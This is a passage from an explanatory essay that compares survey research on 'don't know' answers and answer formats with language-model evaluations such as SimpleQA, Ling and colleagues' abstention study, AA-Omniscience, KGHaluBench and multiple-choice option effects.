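Researchers can press a language model for a best guess in much the same way. Kalai and colleagues gave the SimpleQA questions to two OpenAI models, GPT-5-mini and o4-mini. They first asked the questions without added instructions, then told the models that only correct answers would earn credit, so they should always make their best guess.

| Model and prompt | Correct | Wrong | Unanswered |
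| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| GPT-5-mini, question alone | 16.0% | 20.8% | 63.2% |
| GPT-5-mini, told to guess | 21.8% | 76.7% | 1.5% |
| o4-mini, question alone | 20.6% | 76.8% | 2.6% |
| o4-mini, told to guess | 20.2% | 79.3% | 0.4% |

When both models had to guess, GPT-5-mini was slightly more accurate than o4-mini. It had scored 4.6 points lower on the bare questions because it abstained more often, not because it had less knowledge. The o4-mini result shows that the instruction to guess doesn't improve recall by itself, since o4-mini had rarely abstained and its accuracy barely changed.

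GPT-5-mini's abstentions hid some correct answers, but not many, because it had mostly abstained on questions it was likely to get wrong. When it attempted 61.7 percentage points more of the questions, it got 5.8 points more of them right, so about 9 per cent of the additional answers were correct. On the questions it had originally chosen to answer, it was right about 43 per cent of the time (16.0 out of 36.8).

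The 9 per cent figure assumes that the instruction didn't change how many of the originally attempted questions the model got right. If the model got fewer of those right, more of the additional answers must have been correct. Each percentage point lost this way would raise the 9 per cent figure by about 1.6 points. Kalai and colleagues' totals don't show whether this happened, but a question-by-question comparison would.

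SimpleQA is open-ended, so luck explains less of the gain than it would on a multiple-choice test. But some of the questions ask for a year, and an informed guess at a year will sometimes be right. GPT-5-mini's result therefore looks a lot like Luskin and Bullock's finding that discouraging "don't know" answers to open-ended survey questions brought out some real knowledge, but not much.

Other models' "don't know" answers may conceal more knowledge. Kalai and colleagues also tested Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.5, whose accuracy rose from 37 to 46 per cent when they told it to guess. Their scores for the bare questions imply that it had left about a third of them unanswered. Even if it then attempted all of these, roughly a quarter of the additional answers must have been correct, again assuming that its earlier answers didn't get worse.

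This difference matters when Epoch AI tells models that SimpleQA Verified is "a guessing game", an instruction close to Mondak's remedy. The instruction should help a model like Claude Opus 4.5 more than one like GPT-5-mini, and should do very little for a model that already answers nearly everything. That is an advantage if the aim is to compare what models can recall, but the resulting score no longer shows which models would have abstained when they were likely to be wrong.

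### Adding an option to abstain

Ling, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *LLM Abstention Can Be a Prompt Artifact, in Addition to Genuine Uncertainty*, did the opposite and gave models an extra way to abstain. They used 1,000 questions from two logic tests, FLD and FOLIO. In each question, the model has to decide whether a conclusion is true or false given some premises. All 1,000 had a definite answer, but in one version they added "Unknown" as a third option.

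Three commercial models chose "Unknown" on 34.5 per cent of the questions on average, and their accuracy fell by 19.8 percentage points. Ling and colleagues then replaced "Unknown" with an unrelated word, "Triangular" or "Cerulean". The models chose these words almost as often, and the rate never changed by more than 6.2 points. One model wrote that it would choose "Cerulean" as "a placeholder for uncertainty".

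The abstentions weren't random. When Ling and colleagues ran the questions again with the "Unknown" option still available, the models abstained all three times on 66 per cent of the questions where they had abstained before. The models also chose "Unknown" much more often on a separate set of questions where it was the right answer.

Ling and colleagues removed the extra option and asked the models the questions they had abstained on again. Sturgis, Allum and Smith gave their respondents the same test, but the models did better than chance, getting about 66 per cent right compared with the 50 per cent expected from guessing. If the models either knew an answer or guessed blindly, they knew about 32 per cent of the answers and guessed the rest, because 0.32 + 0.68/2 = 0.66.

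By this estimate, about two-thirds of these abstentions reflected inability, although Ling and colleagues call them "a bias rather than an inability". The remainder, nearly a third, is still a lot of hidden knowledge. In about 41 per cent of the abstentions, the model's written reasoning had already reached the correct answer.

The fall in accuracy overstates how much knowledge the extra option hid. A model that knows nothing scores 50 per cent on true-or-false questions if it has to answer and zero if it always abstains, so accuracy can fall sharply even when the option hides no knowledge. The last column of this table shows the fall after correcting both versions for guessing by subtracting the wrong answers from the correct ones.

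| Model and test | Correct without "Unknown" | Correct with "Unknown" | Chose "Unknown" | Fall in accuracy | Fall after correction |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| DeepSeek-V4-Flash, FLD | 78.4% | 53.0% | 42.4% | 25.4 | 8.4 |
| DeepSeek-V4-Flash, FOLIO | 87.0% | 75.4% | 19.4% | 11.6 | 3.8 |
| GPT-5.4-nano, FLD | 61.9% | 23.2% | 69.4% | 38.7 | 8.0 |
| GPT-5.4-nano, FOLIO | 84.2% | 72.0% | 22.2% | 12.2 | 2.2 |
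| Gemini-3.1-Flash-Lite, FLD | 76.5% | 54.1% | 38.6% | 22.3 | 6.2 |
| Gemini-3.1-Flash-Lite, FOLIO | 88.0% | 79.2% | 15.4% | 8.8 | 2.2 |

The correction reduces the average fall from 19.8 points to about 5. The repeated questions suggest a larger fall of about 11 points, since the models seem to have known the answers to roughly a third of the 34.5 per cent of questions on which they abstained. Both estimates are far below 19.8, though neither is exact, because wrong answers to logic problems often come from mistakes in reasoning rather than blind guesses. GPT-5.4-nano had the largest fall in accuracy on FLD, where it had started only 12 points better than a coin toss, so many of its abstentions there were probably justified.

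It is also doubtful that "Unknown" meant "I don't know" in this experiment. In a logic test, it can mean that the premises don't settle whether the conclusion is true, and that is the correct answer to some questions in both FLD and FOLIO. When Ling and colleagues asked the models to explain their abstentions, the models attributed at least 94.6 per cent of them to the question being unanswerable rather than to their own inability. If those explanations are accurate, many of the abstentions were mistaken judgements that the premises didn't settle the question. The unrelated words may have worked just as well because the models treated any third option as "neither true nor false".

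The results on multiple-choice tests fit this reading. Ling and colleagues added "Unknown" as an option to four of these tests, which covered science, medicine, college subjects and logical reasoning. The models chose it on at most 7.4 per cent of the questions, and no model's accuracy fell by more than 4.2 points on any test. The effect on true-or-false questions remained when Ling and colleagues relabelled the options A, B and C, so the wording of the labels didn't cause it.

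Training probably also plays a part. The smaller versions of Google's Gemma models chose "Unknown" more often after instruction tuning, which trains a model to follow requests, but the gap largely closed in the bigger versions. Ling and colleagues suggest that this training rewards abstaining on difficult questions the same way it does on unanswerable ones, so a model may learn to abstain on difficult questions it could have answered. If so, the smaller models resemble the Mechanical Turk workers, whose earlier tasks had taught them to hold back.

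### When a DK means ignorance

In an ordinary survey of the public, researchers can reasonably treat most "don't know" answers to closed-ended questions as ignorance, except perhaps on very easy questions. Respondents have little to lose by guessing, so those who still say "don't know" usually have little idea of the answer. The evidence comes from pressing people for a guess and from changing the instructions.

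The assumption is less safe when earlier rewards or penalties have made a respondent reluctant to answer, or when the respondent could read the DK option as a claim about the question itself. Either can apply to a language model, and training differs so much between models that a result for one is weak evidence about another. The practical solution is to ask each model its unanswered questions again, tell it to guess, and compare its accuracy with chance. Treating an abstention as ignorance would be a mistake about one time in eleven for GPT-5-mini on SimpleQA, and roughly one time in four or more for Claude Opus 4.5.

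## Willingness to answer and the gaps between groups or models

If "don't know" answers hide little knowledge, counting them all as ignorance barely changes an estimate of what the public as a whole knows, but it can still distort a comparison between groups. Suppose a test understates one group's knowledge by five points and another's by one. Neither error matters much to an average of 55 per cent, but together they shift the gap between the groups by four points, and that gap may be only eight points to begin with. If the errors were equal, they would cancel out.

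### Equal knowledge, unequal scores

In the invented example below, two groups of 100 people get the same four-option question. In each group, 50 people know the answer and 50 don't. The groups differ only in their willingness to answer. Of the 50 who don't know, 40 guess in the bold group and 20 in the cautious group. In both groups, a quarter of the guesses are right.

| | Bold group | Cautious group | Who leads |
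| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Correct / wrong / DK | 60 / 30 / 10 | 55 / 15 / 30 | |
| Accuracy | 60% | 55% | Bold, by 5 |
| Correct minus wrong | 30 | 40 | Cautious, by 10 |
| Accuracy when answering | 67% | 79% | Cautious, by 12 |
| Correction for guessing | 50 | 50 | Nobody |
| Accuracy if everyone must answer | 62.5% | 62.5% | Nobody |

The correction for guessing closes the gap only because the guesses are blind. If the unsure people could all rule out two options, half of their guesses would be right, and accuracy would be 70 per cent in the bold group and 60 per cent in the cautious one. After the correction, the bold group would still be almost seven points ahead. Making everyone answer would give both groups 75 per cent. It is therefore the safer remedy when people have partial knowledge, although it makes scores depend more on luck.

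With blind guessing, even a modest gap in accuracy requires a big difference in how willing the groups are to answer. The bold group answered 20 percentage points more often than the cautious group, but this raised its accuracy by only five points. For the gap to be larger, more of the options would have to be easy to rule out, or one group would have to be much more reluctant to answer.

### The gender gap in political knowledge

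Men outscore women on political knowledge questions in most surveys. *Using surveys to assess students' political knowledge* cites work by Fortin-Rittberger that found significant gaps in nearly all of 47 democracies. Women also say "don't know" more often, so some of the gap could come from a difference in willingness to answer. Mondak and Anderson (2004) estimated that roughly half of it did. They called this a "response set effect", one that comes from people's habits in answering surveys rather than from what they know.

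Lizotte and Sidman later put the share lower, at nearly 36 per cent. One of their methods was a three-parameter item response model, which estimates people's knowledge and the difficulty of the questions together:

P(correct) = c + (1 − c) / (1 + exp[−a(θ − b)])

Here θ is the person's knowledge, b is the question's difficulty, and a is how sharply the question separates people who know more from people who know less. The third parameter, c, accounts for guessing. It is the chance that someone with no knowledge gets the question right. Cor and Sood applied a different adjustment for guessing to Deliberative Polls, which halved the gap.

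These methods work out how much people guessed from their answers. An item response tree also models the decision to answer. *Using surveys to assess students’ political knowledge* applies one to telephone interviews with 950 high school seniors in ten U.S. states. The tree splits every response into two steps. A student first says "don't know" or attempts an answer, and the attempt then turns out right or wrong. If A is the chance of an attempt and C is the chance that an attempt is correct, then:

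- P(don't know) = 1 − A
- P(wrong) = A × (1 − C)
- P(correct) = A × C

Suppose two students both have a C of 0.8, but one attempts 95 per cent of the questions and the other 80 per cent. The first should get 76 per cent right and the second 64 per cent. An ordinary score would show this as a 12-point gap in knowledge, but in the tree, the whole gap comes from the first step.

When the analysis treated DKs as wrong answers, young men had a 79 per cent chance of answering correctly and young women 70 per cent, a gap of 0.505 in the logarithm of the odds, the scale such models use. When the tree separated the two steps, the gap in knowledge fell to 0.284, which was about 56 per cent of the original gap and still statistically significant.

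The students also differed much more in their willingness to answer (a variance of 4.30) than in their knowledge (0.74). Students who answered more often also tended to know more (a correlation of 0.64). This fits Jessee's finding that a DK indicates less knowledge than a wrong answer, and it is a reason not to treat willingness to answer as pure noise.

The surviving share could be too low. The tree estimates knowledge from the questions students attempt, and cautious students presumably skip the ones they are least sure about. That would raise their success rate on the rest, just as the cautious group in the invented example got 79 per cent of its attempts right without knowing any more. The tree allows for a link between a student's general willingness to answer and general knowledge, but not for students choosing which questions to skip. The 0.505 and 0.284 also come from different models,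 so their ratio is only a rough guide.

### Letting people say "probably"

Another possible remedy is to let people express doubt while still giving an answer. Vidigal (2024), in *The impact of question format on knowledge about politics and government*, tested this by asking 2,161 people six questions each. Some got multiple-choice questions with a follow-up about how certain they were. Others rated statements such as "Democrats have a majority of seats in the U.S. House of Representatives" as definitely true, probably true, probably false or definitely false. Within each format, Vidigal also randomized who saw a DK option.

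| Format | Gender gap without a DK option | Gender gap with a DK option | Average DKs, men | Average DKs, women |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Multiple choice | 0.06 | 0.18 | 0.45 | 0.65 |
| Certainty | 0.80 | 0.80 | 0.56 | 0.85 |

(The gap is men's average knowledge score minus women's.)

On multiple-choice questions, the gap was only a third as large when there was no "don't know" option. This evidence is weaker than it looks, because the p-values Vidigal reports imply a margin of error of about 0.13 on a difference of 0.12. Mondak and Anderson would have predicted the direction of the change, but the estimate of its size could easily be off.

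In the certainty format, the DK option made no difference to the gap between men and women. Vidigal takes this as a sign that the format evaluates them more equitably. But the gap was more than four times the larger of the two multiple-choice gaps. Vidigal had also expected the format to make women more willing to answer, but it didn't. They still gave more DKs than men, by 0.29 of a question compared with 0.20 in multiple choice.

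The format probably gives less credit for a correct "probably" than for a correct "definitely", since scores were low, averaging about 2.0 for men and 1.2 for women, and Vidigal attributes this to people admitting that they were unsure. If women say "probably" where equally confident men say "definitely", the format has only replaced one difference in response style with another. If women are less confident, the gap is a difference in knowledge under Bullock and Lenz's definition, which requires confident belief. The experiment doesn't show which explanation is correct.

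Excluding the certainty format, between a third and two-thirds of the gender gap remains in these studies, and about half or more remains in all of them except Vidigal's. Willingness to answer therefore matters a lot for the comparison between men and women.

### Four models, with and without an instruction to answer

Language models differ in willingness to answer at least as much as people do. Telling models to guess reversed the ranking of GPT-5-mini and o4-mini and also changed the gaps between four larger models that Kalai and colleagues tested on SimpleQA in February 2026.

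| Model | Correct, no rule stated | Unanswered, no rule stated | Correct minus wrong, no rule stated | Correct, told to always answer |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Gemini 3 Pro | 71% | 1% | 43 | 71% |
| GPT-5 | 49% | 7% | 5 | 50% |
| Grok 4 | 49% | 4% | 2 | 49% |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 37% | 33% | 7 | 46% |

(The unanswered shares follow from the other scores and may be off by a point or two because of rounding.)

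GPT-5 led Claude Opus 4.5 by 12 points when the prompt stated no rule and by 4 when both models were instructed to answer. About two-thirds of the gap therefore came from Claude's abstentions. Abstentions accounted for only about a quarter of Gemini 3 Pro's lead over Claude, which fell from 34 points to 25. GPT-5 and Grok 4 already answered nearly everything, so the instruction barely affected the comparison between them.

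The third column of figures rescores the replies that the models gave when no rule was stated, subtracting a point for each error. This moves Claude from last place to second, two points ahead of GPT-5. As with the invented groups, changing only the scoring reverses the order.

Kalai and colleagues warn that this was "not a controlled evaluation across models". They ran each model on its default settings, without tuning them or equalising running costs, so one model may have done more reasoning per question than another. Chance is unlikely to explain a four-point gap on more than 4,000 questions, but the settings might. The nine-point rise in Claude's accuracy is better evidence about willingness to answer, because it comes from comparing the model with itself.

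### The same successes with twice the errors

Models with the same number of successes can also make different numbers of errors because some are more willing to answer. *KGHaluBench* (Robertson, Liang and colleagues, 2026) tested 25 models on questions about people, businesses, paintings and other subjects drawn at random from Wikidata, a public database of facts. For each question, a model had to write an overview of about 200 words that included three particular facts, such as the actor Robin Williams's occupation, place of birth and children.

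An automatic filter first identifies abstentions, then compares the remaining replies with a description of the subject. Replies that are similar enough count as "aligned" and go on to a check of the three facts. The rest count as hallucinations. Two small models had identical alignment rates.

| | Llama-3.1-8B | Gemma-2-9B |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Aligned | 38.8% | 38.8% |
| Abstained | 31.2% | 2.5% |
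| Hallucinated | 30.0% | 58.7% |
| Hallucinated, as a share of attempts | 43.6% | 60.2% |
| Overall score | 28.9% | 19.5% |

Gemma hallucinated almost twice as often as Llama, partly because it attempted nearly every question. Leaving abstentions out of the calculation reduces the difference from 29 percentage points to 17.

Robertson and colleagues take the identical alignment rates to mean that the two models have an equivalent breadth of knowledge, but the models may differ in knowledge as well as in willingness to answer. Both reached 38.8 per cent, though Llama attempted only 69 per cent of the questions and Gemma attempted 97 per cent. If pressing Llama for an answer had produced even a few more aligned replies, its rate would have been higher than Gemma's. Only a run in which both models have to answer would show how much their knowledge differs.

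The overall score also depends on willingness to answer. A reply can earn up to three points for its facts, and an abstention earns one. Abstentions added about 10.4 percentage points to Llama's score and 0.8 to Gemma's, which accounts for nearly all of Llama's lead. Both models earned between 18 and 19 percentage points from facts. A model that abstained on every question would score about 33 per cent, higher than six of the 25 models that Robertson and colleagues tested.

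With the same credit for abstaining, two OpenAI models had similar overall scores, 49.6 per cent for GPT-5-mini and 48.1 for GPT-4.1-mini. But GPT-5-mini abstained on half of the questions and GPT-4.1-mini on almost none. About a third of GPT-5-mini's score came from abstaining.

### Net scores and hallucination rates

AA-Omniscience is a larger test from Artificial Analysis, a company that compares AI models. Jackson, Keating and colleagues (2025), in *AA-Omniscience*, describe its 6,000 short-answer questions, which an AI system wrote from authoritative sources on subjects such as law, health and software. The prompt tells models to answer only if they are confident, and says that abstaining is better than being wrong. A second model then grades each reply as correct (c), partially correct (p), incorrect (i) or not attempted (a). Besides accuracy, Jackson and colleagues calculate two measures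 from these counts:

- Omniscience Index = 100 × (c − i) / (c + p + i + a)
- Hallucination rate = i / (p + i + a)

The index, now called the net score, subtracts a point for each wrong answer, so answering raises the expected score only if the model is more than 50 per cent likely to be right. The hallucination rate is the share of questions a model answered wrongly out of those it failed to get right, rather than out of all those it answered. GPT-5, on its high reasoning setting, had 39 per cent accuracy and a hallucination rate of 81 per cent. It therefore answered 81 per cent of the remaining 61 per cent wrongly, or about 49 per cent of all the questions.

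With accuracy and the hallucination rate both in per cent, the three measures fit together exactly:

index = accuracy − hallucination rate × (100 − accuracy) / 100

By this formula, GPT-5's index was about −10. Claude 4.5 Haiku had only 16 per cent accuracy but a hallucination rate of 26 per cent, which gave it an index of about −6. It therefore ranked above GPT-5, which gave more than twice as many correct answers. The index doesn't rank models by knowledge, though its order may be right for a user who is harmed by a wrong answer as much as they are helped by a right one.

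The hallucination rate is an even worse measure of knowledge. In the invented example at the start of this section, it would be 75 per cent for the bold group (30 of 40) and 33 per cent for the cautious one (15 of 45), although both groups know the same amount. A model can have a very low rate simply by abstaining. In early September 2026, a very small model called MiniCPM5-1B had the lowest rate on Artificial Analysis' *AA-Omniscience* leaderboard, at 1 per cent. GPT-6 Astra had the highest index, at 44.

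A model that abstained on every question would score zero on the index. Jackson and colleagues acknowledge that a score of zero would have ranked fourth of the 36 models in their first results, because only three scored above zero. Claude 4.1 Opus scored highest, at 4.8. Artificial Analysis (2025) attributed Anthropic's lead to low hallucination rates, and the positions of OpenAI and xAI mainly to accuracy.

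Gemini 3 Pro soon passed Claude 4.1 Opus by answering more questions correctly. According to The Decoder's *Gemini 3 Pro tops new AI reliability benchmark*, it scored 13 on the index, and its accuracy was 14 points higher than Grok 4's, the previous best. Those figures imply that it answered about 53 per cent of questions correctly and 40 per cent incorrectly, a hallucination rate of around 85 per cent. A model can therefore top the index even if it usually gives a wrong answer instead of declining when it doesn't know the answer.

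### What the newest models score

The best models now score far above zero, so abstaining on everything is no longer competitive. Artificial Analysis' *AA-Omniscience v1.1* (2026) uses a harder set of questions, because the company removed those that models answered too easily. Most scores fell as a result and aren't comparable with earlier ones. In early November 2026, Gemini 4 Carbon led the leaderboard with a net score of 54, followed by Claude Opus 5.5 with 48 and Claude Fable 5.1 with 46. Fable 5.1 had the highest accuracy, and Gemini 4 Argon had the lowest hallucination rate, at 4 per cent.

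| | Gemini 4 Carbon | Claude Fable 5.1 |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Net score | 54 | 46 |
| Accuracy | about 59% | 68% |
| Wrong answers, as a share of all questions | about 5% | about 22% |
| Hallucination rate | 11% | about 69% |

(Figures marked "about" follow from the formula above.)

Fable 5.1 got more questions right than Carbon, but it also got more than four times as many wrong. Its higher score doesn't show that it knows more, because Carbon gave no answer, or only a partial one, to about 37 per cent of the questions. If Carbon got a quarter of those right when told to guess, it would match Fable's accuracy. Claude Opus 4.5 got roughly a quarter right when told to guess on the SimpleQA questions it had first left unanswered.

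In that test, Gemini 3 Pro answered nearly everything and Claude Opus 4.5 abstained on a third of the questions. That pattern has also reversed since then, and Google's newer models now abstain more often than Anthropic's. A developer's older models are therefore a poor guide to how readily its newer ones will answer.

A model's willingness to answer can change from one version to the next without much effect on its net score. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026), which reports the company's own tests of Fable 5.1 and its less restricted counterpart, Claude Mythos 5.1, gives Mythos 5.1 a net score of 0.57, or 57 on Artificial Analysis's scale. Its predecessor, Mythos 5, scored slightly higher, but the difference is within the margin of error. Mythos 5.1 abstained less and gave more correct answers and more wrong ones. Each wrong answer cancels out a correct one in the net score, so if the two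 versions know about the same amount, about half of the additional answers must have been right. Judged by accuracy alone, Mythos 5.1 would seem to know more than Mythos 5.

Artificial Analysis gave Fable 5.1 a score of 43 in early September, 14 points below Anthropic's figure for Mythos 5.1. The two are the same underlying model, so the gap can't come from a difference in what that model knows. Fable's safeguards route some questions on sensitive subjects to other Claude models, which could explain part of the gap, and the prompt or the grading may explain some of the rest. Anthropic used only the public questions, but these are probably not much easier than the private ones, because Artificial Analysis later found an average difference of 0.2 points between the two sets across 86 models. The 14-point gap is larger than the eight points that separated first place from third in November.

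## Answer options, recognition and recall

A list of answer options can change a score even when everyone answers every question. Psychologists distinguish recall, which is producing an answer from memory, from recognition, which is identifying it when you see it. Open-ended questions test recall and closed-ended questions test recognition. Recognition is usually easier, so someone who can't come up with John Roberts's name may still pick it from a list.

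Gibson and Caldeira relied on this difference to defend the public. The share of correct answers was 39 percentage points higher on their closed-ended question about Roberts than on an open-ended one. According to Ohio State University's Mershon Center, they concluded that ordinary Americans know much more about the Supreme Court than earlier research had found, though they had also accepted a wider range of answers as correct. They strongly doubted that the choice of options could explain such a large gap.

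### Bullock and Rader's experiment

Bullock and Rader tested that doubt in an experiment in March 2017. They preregistered it, publishing their hypotheses and planned analysis in advance. In the experiment, 1,961 US adults answered six questions about the Supreme Court and the Senate's leadership. For each question, each person got one of five versions at random. One version was open-ended, and the other four were closed-ended, with either three or five options and either easy or difficult distractors. All the closed-ended versions also offered "don't know".

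The difficult distractors for the chief justice question were two former chief justices, William Rehnquist and Earl Warren, and two of Roberts's colleagues on the court, Clarence Thomas and Antonin Scalia. The easy ones were Theodore Olson, Mark Rockefeller, Homer Stille Cummings and J. Harvie Wilkinson III, who had never been prominent in public life. In six more questions, only the number of options varied.

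Offering five options instead of three lowered the share of correct answers by 12 percentage points. Using difficult distractors instead of easy ones lowered it by 24 points.

| Version of the question | Correct answers compared with open-ended |
| --- | --- |
| Three options, easy distractors | +35 points |
| Average of all closed-ended versions | +21 points |
| Five options, difficult distractors | +6 points |

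The two extreme closed-ended versions differ by 29 points, more than the average difference between closed-ended and open-ended questions. With five options and difficult distractors, not many more people could recognise the answer than could recall it. So closed-ended questions don't always make the public appear more knowledgeable than open-ended ones do.

Bullock and Rader describe two reports that a researcher could have written from their data. In one, 39 per cent of people, on average, knew the answers, and in the other, 68 per cent did. The share who knew that three women served on the court would be 28 per cent in one report and 74 per cent in the other. Bullock and Rader recommend asking several versions of each question.

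The six-point figure might be higher for other questions. The number of women on a nine-member court must be between zero and nine, so people can guess it without seeing a list. Names are harder to guess, so the open-ended version may be a purer test of recall for them.

### Why longer and harder lists lower scores

Bullock and Rader propose two mechanisms. The first is that extra options make a blind guess less likely to succeed, and an option that looks more plausible than the truth attracts people making an educated guess. The second is that longer or more plausible lists take more effort to think through, so some people will "satisfice", or settle for an answer that seems good enough.

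Blind guessing can explain only part of the 12-point effect. Going from three options to five lowers the chance of a lucky guess from 33 to 20 per cent, which would lower scores by 13 points if everyone guessed blindly. Many people knew the answers, so guessing must have had a smaller effect than that. The rest must come from longer lists containing more tempting names or from people making less effort, and the experiment can't separate these.

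Lee and Son (2026), in *Pushing the Boundaries of Multiple Choice Evaluation to One Hundred Options*, ran a similar experiment on language models. In each question, a model had to find the one misspelled sentence in a list of Korean sentences. Lee and Son used the same 30 misspelled sentences throughout, but varied the length of the list and drew the other sentences from either an easy pool or a mixed pool that included harder ones. The scores below are corrected for guessing, so 0 is the score expected from random guessing and 100 is perfect.

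| Model | Easy pool, 4 options | Easy pool, 100 options | Mixed pool, 4 options | Mixed pool, 100 options |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Gemini 3 Pro | 100 | 99 | 98 | 86 |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 99 | 98 | 96 | 71 |
| A.X-4.0 | 97 | 95 | 85 | 56 |
| HyperCLOVAX Think | 99 | 80 | 90 | 20 |
| EXAONE 4.0 | 100 | 71 | 75 | 13 |

Lee and Son conclude that short lists make models look more competent than they are. But some of the drop in accuracy on longer lists would occur with any imperfect model. If a model had a 1 in 250 chance of ranking each correct sentence as worse than the misspelled one, it would be right 98.8 per cent of the time with three distractors and about 67 per cent with 99. Gemini 3 Pro started at 98.8 per cent on the mixed pool, before the correction for luck, and fell only to 86 per cent.

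The same arithmetic predicts about 95 per cent for EXAONE on the long easy lists, but it scored 71, so something else went wrong there. On the long mixed lists, EXAONE chose one of the first ten sentences 31 percentage points more often than the right answer was among them, and HyperCLOVAX did so by 53 points. This looks a lot like satisficing. Lee and Son also padded shorter lists with extra text, and the results suggest that length alone wasn't the main problem.

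The mechanical effect is clearer with short lists. *CLEAR* (Guo, Yan and colleagues, 2026) gave 17 models medical exam questions with one distractor and then added more. A small version of Alibaba's Qwen 2.5 lost 14 points with the second distractor and another 7 with the third, while the largest version lost 7 and 4. A blind guesser would lose 17 and 8, so the small model's losses are about what we'd expect if it was guessing on most questions.

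Distractors should matter less when a model can work out the answer without them. *Is Large Language Model Performance on Reasoning Tasks Impacted by Different Ways Questions Are Asked?* (2025) found no significant difference between 5 and 11 options on maths word problems for GPT-4o and the Llama models it tested. On a different set of reasoning questions, the number of options made a significant difference for every model.

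### Choosing the nearest option

A model can also work out the wrong answer and still choose the right option. Ran, Ma and colleagues (2026), in *Execution-grounded evaluation reveals hidden failures in language-model calculations for environmental science*, gave models 670 atmospheric science problems twice, once with four options and once with none, when the models had to write a program that computed the answer. The table shows the three models that Ran and colleagues tested in both formats themselves. The multiple-choice scores are corrected for lucky guesses, and a computed answer counts as correct if it is within 20 per cent of the reference answer.

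| Model | With options | Without options | Gap in points |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 92.7% | 61.9% | 30.8 |
| DeepSeek-V4-Flash | 84.1% | 45.8% | 38.3 |
| GPT-5.5 | 73.5% | 53.0% | 20.5 |

The models' written answers show how the options helped. When a model's program gave a badly wrong number, the same model often reached that number in the multiple-choice version too, and then chose the closest option. In the clearest cases, it wrote that its result wasn't on the list. The correction for guessing doesn't remove these correct answers, because the model isn't choosing at random.

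Part of the gap comes from faulty answer keys, which Ran and colleagues found in 19 of the 67 templates behind the problems. Removing those templates raised scores without options by 6 to 18 points but scores with options by only 2 to 6, because a model can pick the keyed option even when the key is wrong. A gap of 12 to 27 points remained across the six models they compared. Having to write a program could explain some of that for weak models, but on another set of problems the stronger models did about as well in prose as when they wrote a program.

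### Answering without the question

A model can sometimes pick the right answer from the options alone. In *Answer Matching Outperforms Multiple Choice for Language Model Evaluation*, Chandak, Goel and colleagues (2025) trained a small model, Qwen3-4B, to choose the right option without seeing the question. On items not used in its training, it got 39 per cent right on MMLU, which has four options, and 41 per cent on MMLU-Pro, a harder version with ten options, where random guessing would get 10 per cent. A language model wrote the extra wrong options in MMLU-Pro, and Qwen3-4B seems to have learned to tell them apart from the right answers.

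Training a model on the answer options can reveal cues in them, but a model without this training may not use those cues. When Chandak and colleagues asked the same small model to answer MMLU-Pro from the options without this training, it got only 23 per cent. Larger models do better, even without it. In *Test-Time Reasoners Are Strategic Multiple-Choice Test-Takers*, Balepur, Desai and Rudinger (2025) found that GPT-5 could answer 55.7 per cent of ARC's school science questions from the options alone.

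The researchers read 180 of the explanations that three models gave for their choices. In some, the models relied on shallow cues. One question was about which object demonstrates an exothermic reaction, and the options were a car engine, a refrigerator, a frying pan and a glass bottle. Gemini 2.5 Pro, which saw only the options, chose the engine because it was the only one that didn't belong in a kitchen. When the researchers replaced the engine with a gas stove, the model chose the bottle. In other explanations, the models recalled facts about the options, ruled out false statements or tried to reconstruct the missing question. Their reconstructions matched the original in 83 per cent of the cases where they answered correctly and 9 per cent of those where they answered wrongly.

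A model that works out the missing question and then answers it probably knows the fact, so we shouldn't subtract its score without the question from its ordinary score. The two scores can overlap almost completely. In *Is Your Large Language Model Knowledgeable or a Choices-Only Cheater?*, Balepur and Rudinger (2024) tested 12 earlier models on 820 items selected to detect reliance on shortcuts in the answer options. They found no sign that the models relied on these shortcuts when they could see the question.

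### Changing the order of the options

A model that knows an answer should choose it wherever it appears in the list of options. *Safety Under Scaffolding* (2026) cites earlier work in which reordering the options changed accuracy by 13 to 75 per cent. In *A, B, C, or Stable?*, Hanna and Feng (2026) rotated the options of 1,140 MMLU questions so that each option appeared in every position, and counted how often a model's choice changed.

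| Model | Correct | Choice changed with the order |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 84.5% | 22.5% |
| GPT-4.1 mini | 81.8% | 20.3% |
| Qwen 2.5 7B | 74.3% | 31.2% |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 59.1% | 54.7% |

Llama gave the same answer in every order on only 45.3 per cent of the questions. Even if all of those answers were right, about 14 of its 59 points would still have come from questions where the order affected its choice. The equivalent minimum for GPT-4.1 mini is about 2 of 82 points. The true figures are higher, because some of the stable answers must have been wrong.

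Measuring accuracy or checking whether a model favours a particular letter doesn't reveal this instability. Asking Llama to reason before answering made it almost equally accurate wherever the right answer appeared, but its choice still changed on 53 per cent of the questions when the options were reordered. An unstable choice usually indicates partial knowledge or ignorance, so asking each question with the options in several orders is an easy way to identify correct answers that might be due to luck.

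### Matching free answers to a reference

Researchers can avoid all of these problems by removing the options. Luo, Vu and colleagues (2023) did this early on in *Systematic Assessment of Factual Knowledge in Large Language Models*, using facts such as where a person was born. ChatGPT correctly answered about 77 per cent of the true-or-false questions it attempted, 51 to 64 per cent of multiple-choice questions, and 2 to 20 per cent of short-answer questions. The distractors were random, much like Bullock and Rader's easy ones, so they probably inflated the recognition scores.

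Free answers have always been hard to grade. Chandak and colleagues used answer matching, in which a second model checks each reply against the reference answer, as in SimpleQA. They compared it with multiple choice on maths problems whose free answers software can reliably check. On a scale where 1 is perfect agreement with the software and 0 is agreement by chance, answer matching scored 0.97 even with a very small model as the grader. Multiple choice scored 0.26, and 85 per cent of its errors were credit for questions the model couldn't answer without options.

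On GPQA Diamond, a set of graduate science questions, removing the answer options lowered accuracy by more than 20 points, and the best model tested in 2025 scored about 60 per cent without them. Several of OpenAI's smaller models moved up the rankings, while some openly available models that had done well at multiple choice moved down.

Options can also lead a model away from a correct answer it would have given without them. *LongAudioSpan* (2026), a test of how well models understand long recordings, asked five commercial models the same questions with and without answer options. In 19 per cent of cases, a model succeeded only with options, and in 6 per cent it succeeded only without them. The rest were successes in both formats, failures in both, or partly correct free answers. On one question, all five models answered correctly in their own words, but four chose a more dramatic wrong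 answer when given options.

*Where Do Apparent LLM Clinical Triage Failures Arise?* (2026) describes a similar problem when Gemma 4B, a small Google model, judged how urgently patients needed care. The model scored lower on multiple choice than in free text because it chose B in 14 cases where the answer was C. It answered 13 of those cases correctly in free text. Shuffling the options raised its multiple-choice score to the level of its free-text score.

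### Facts a model recognises but can't recall

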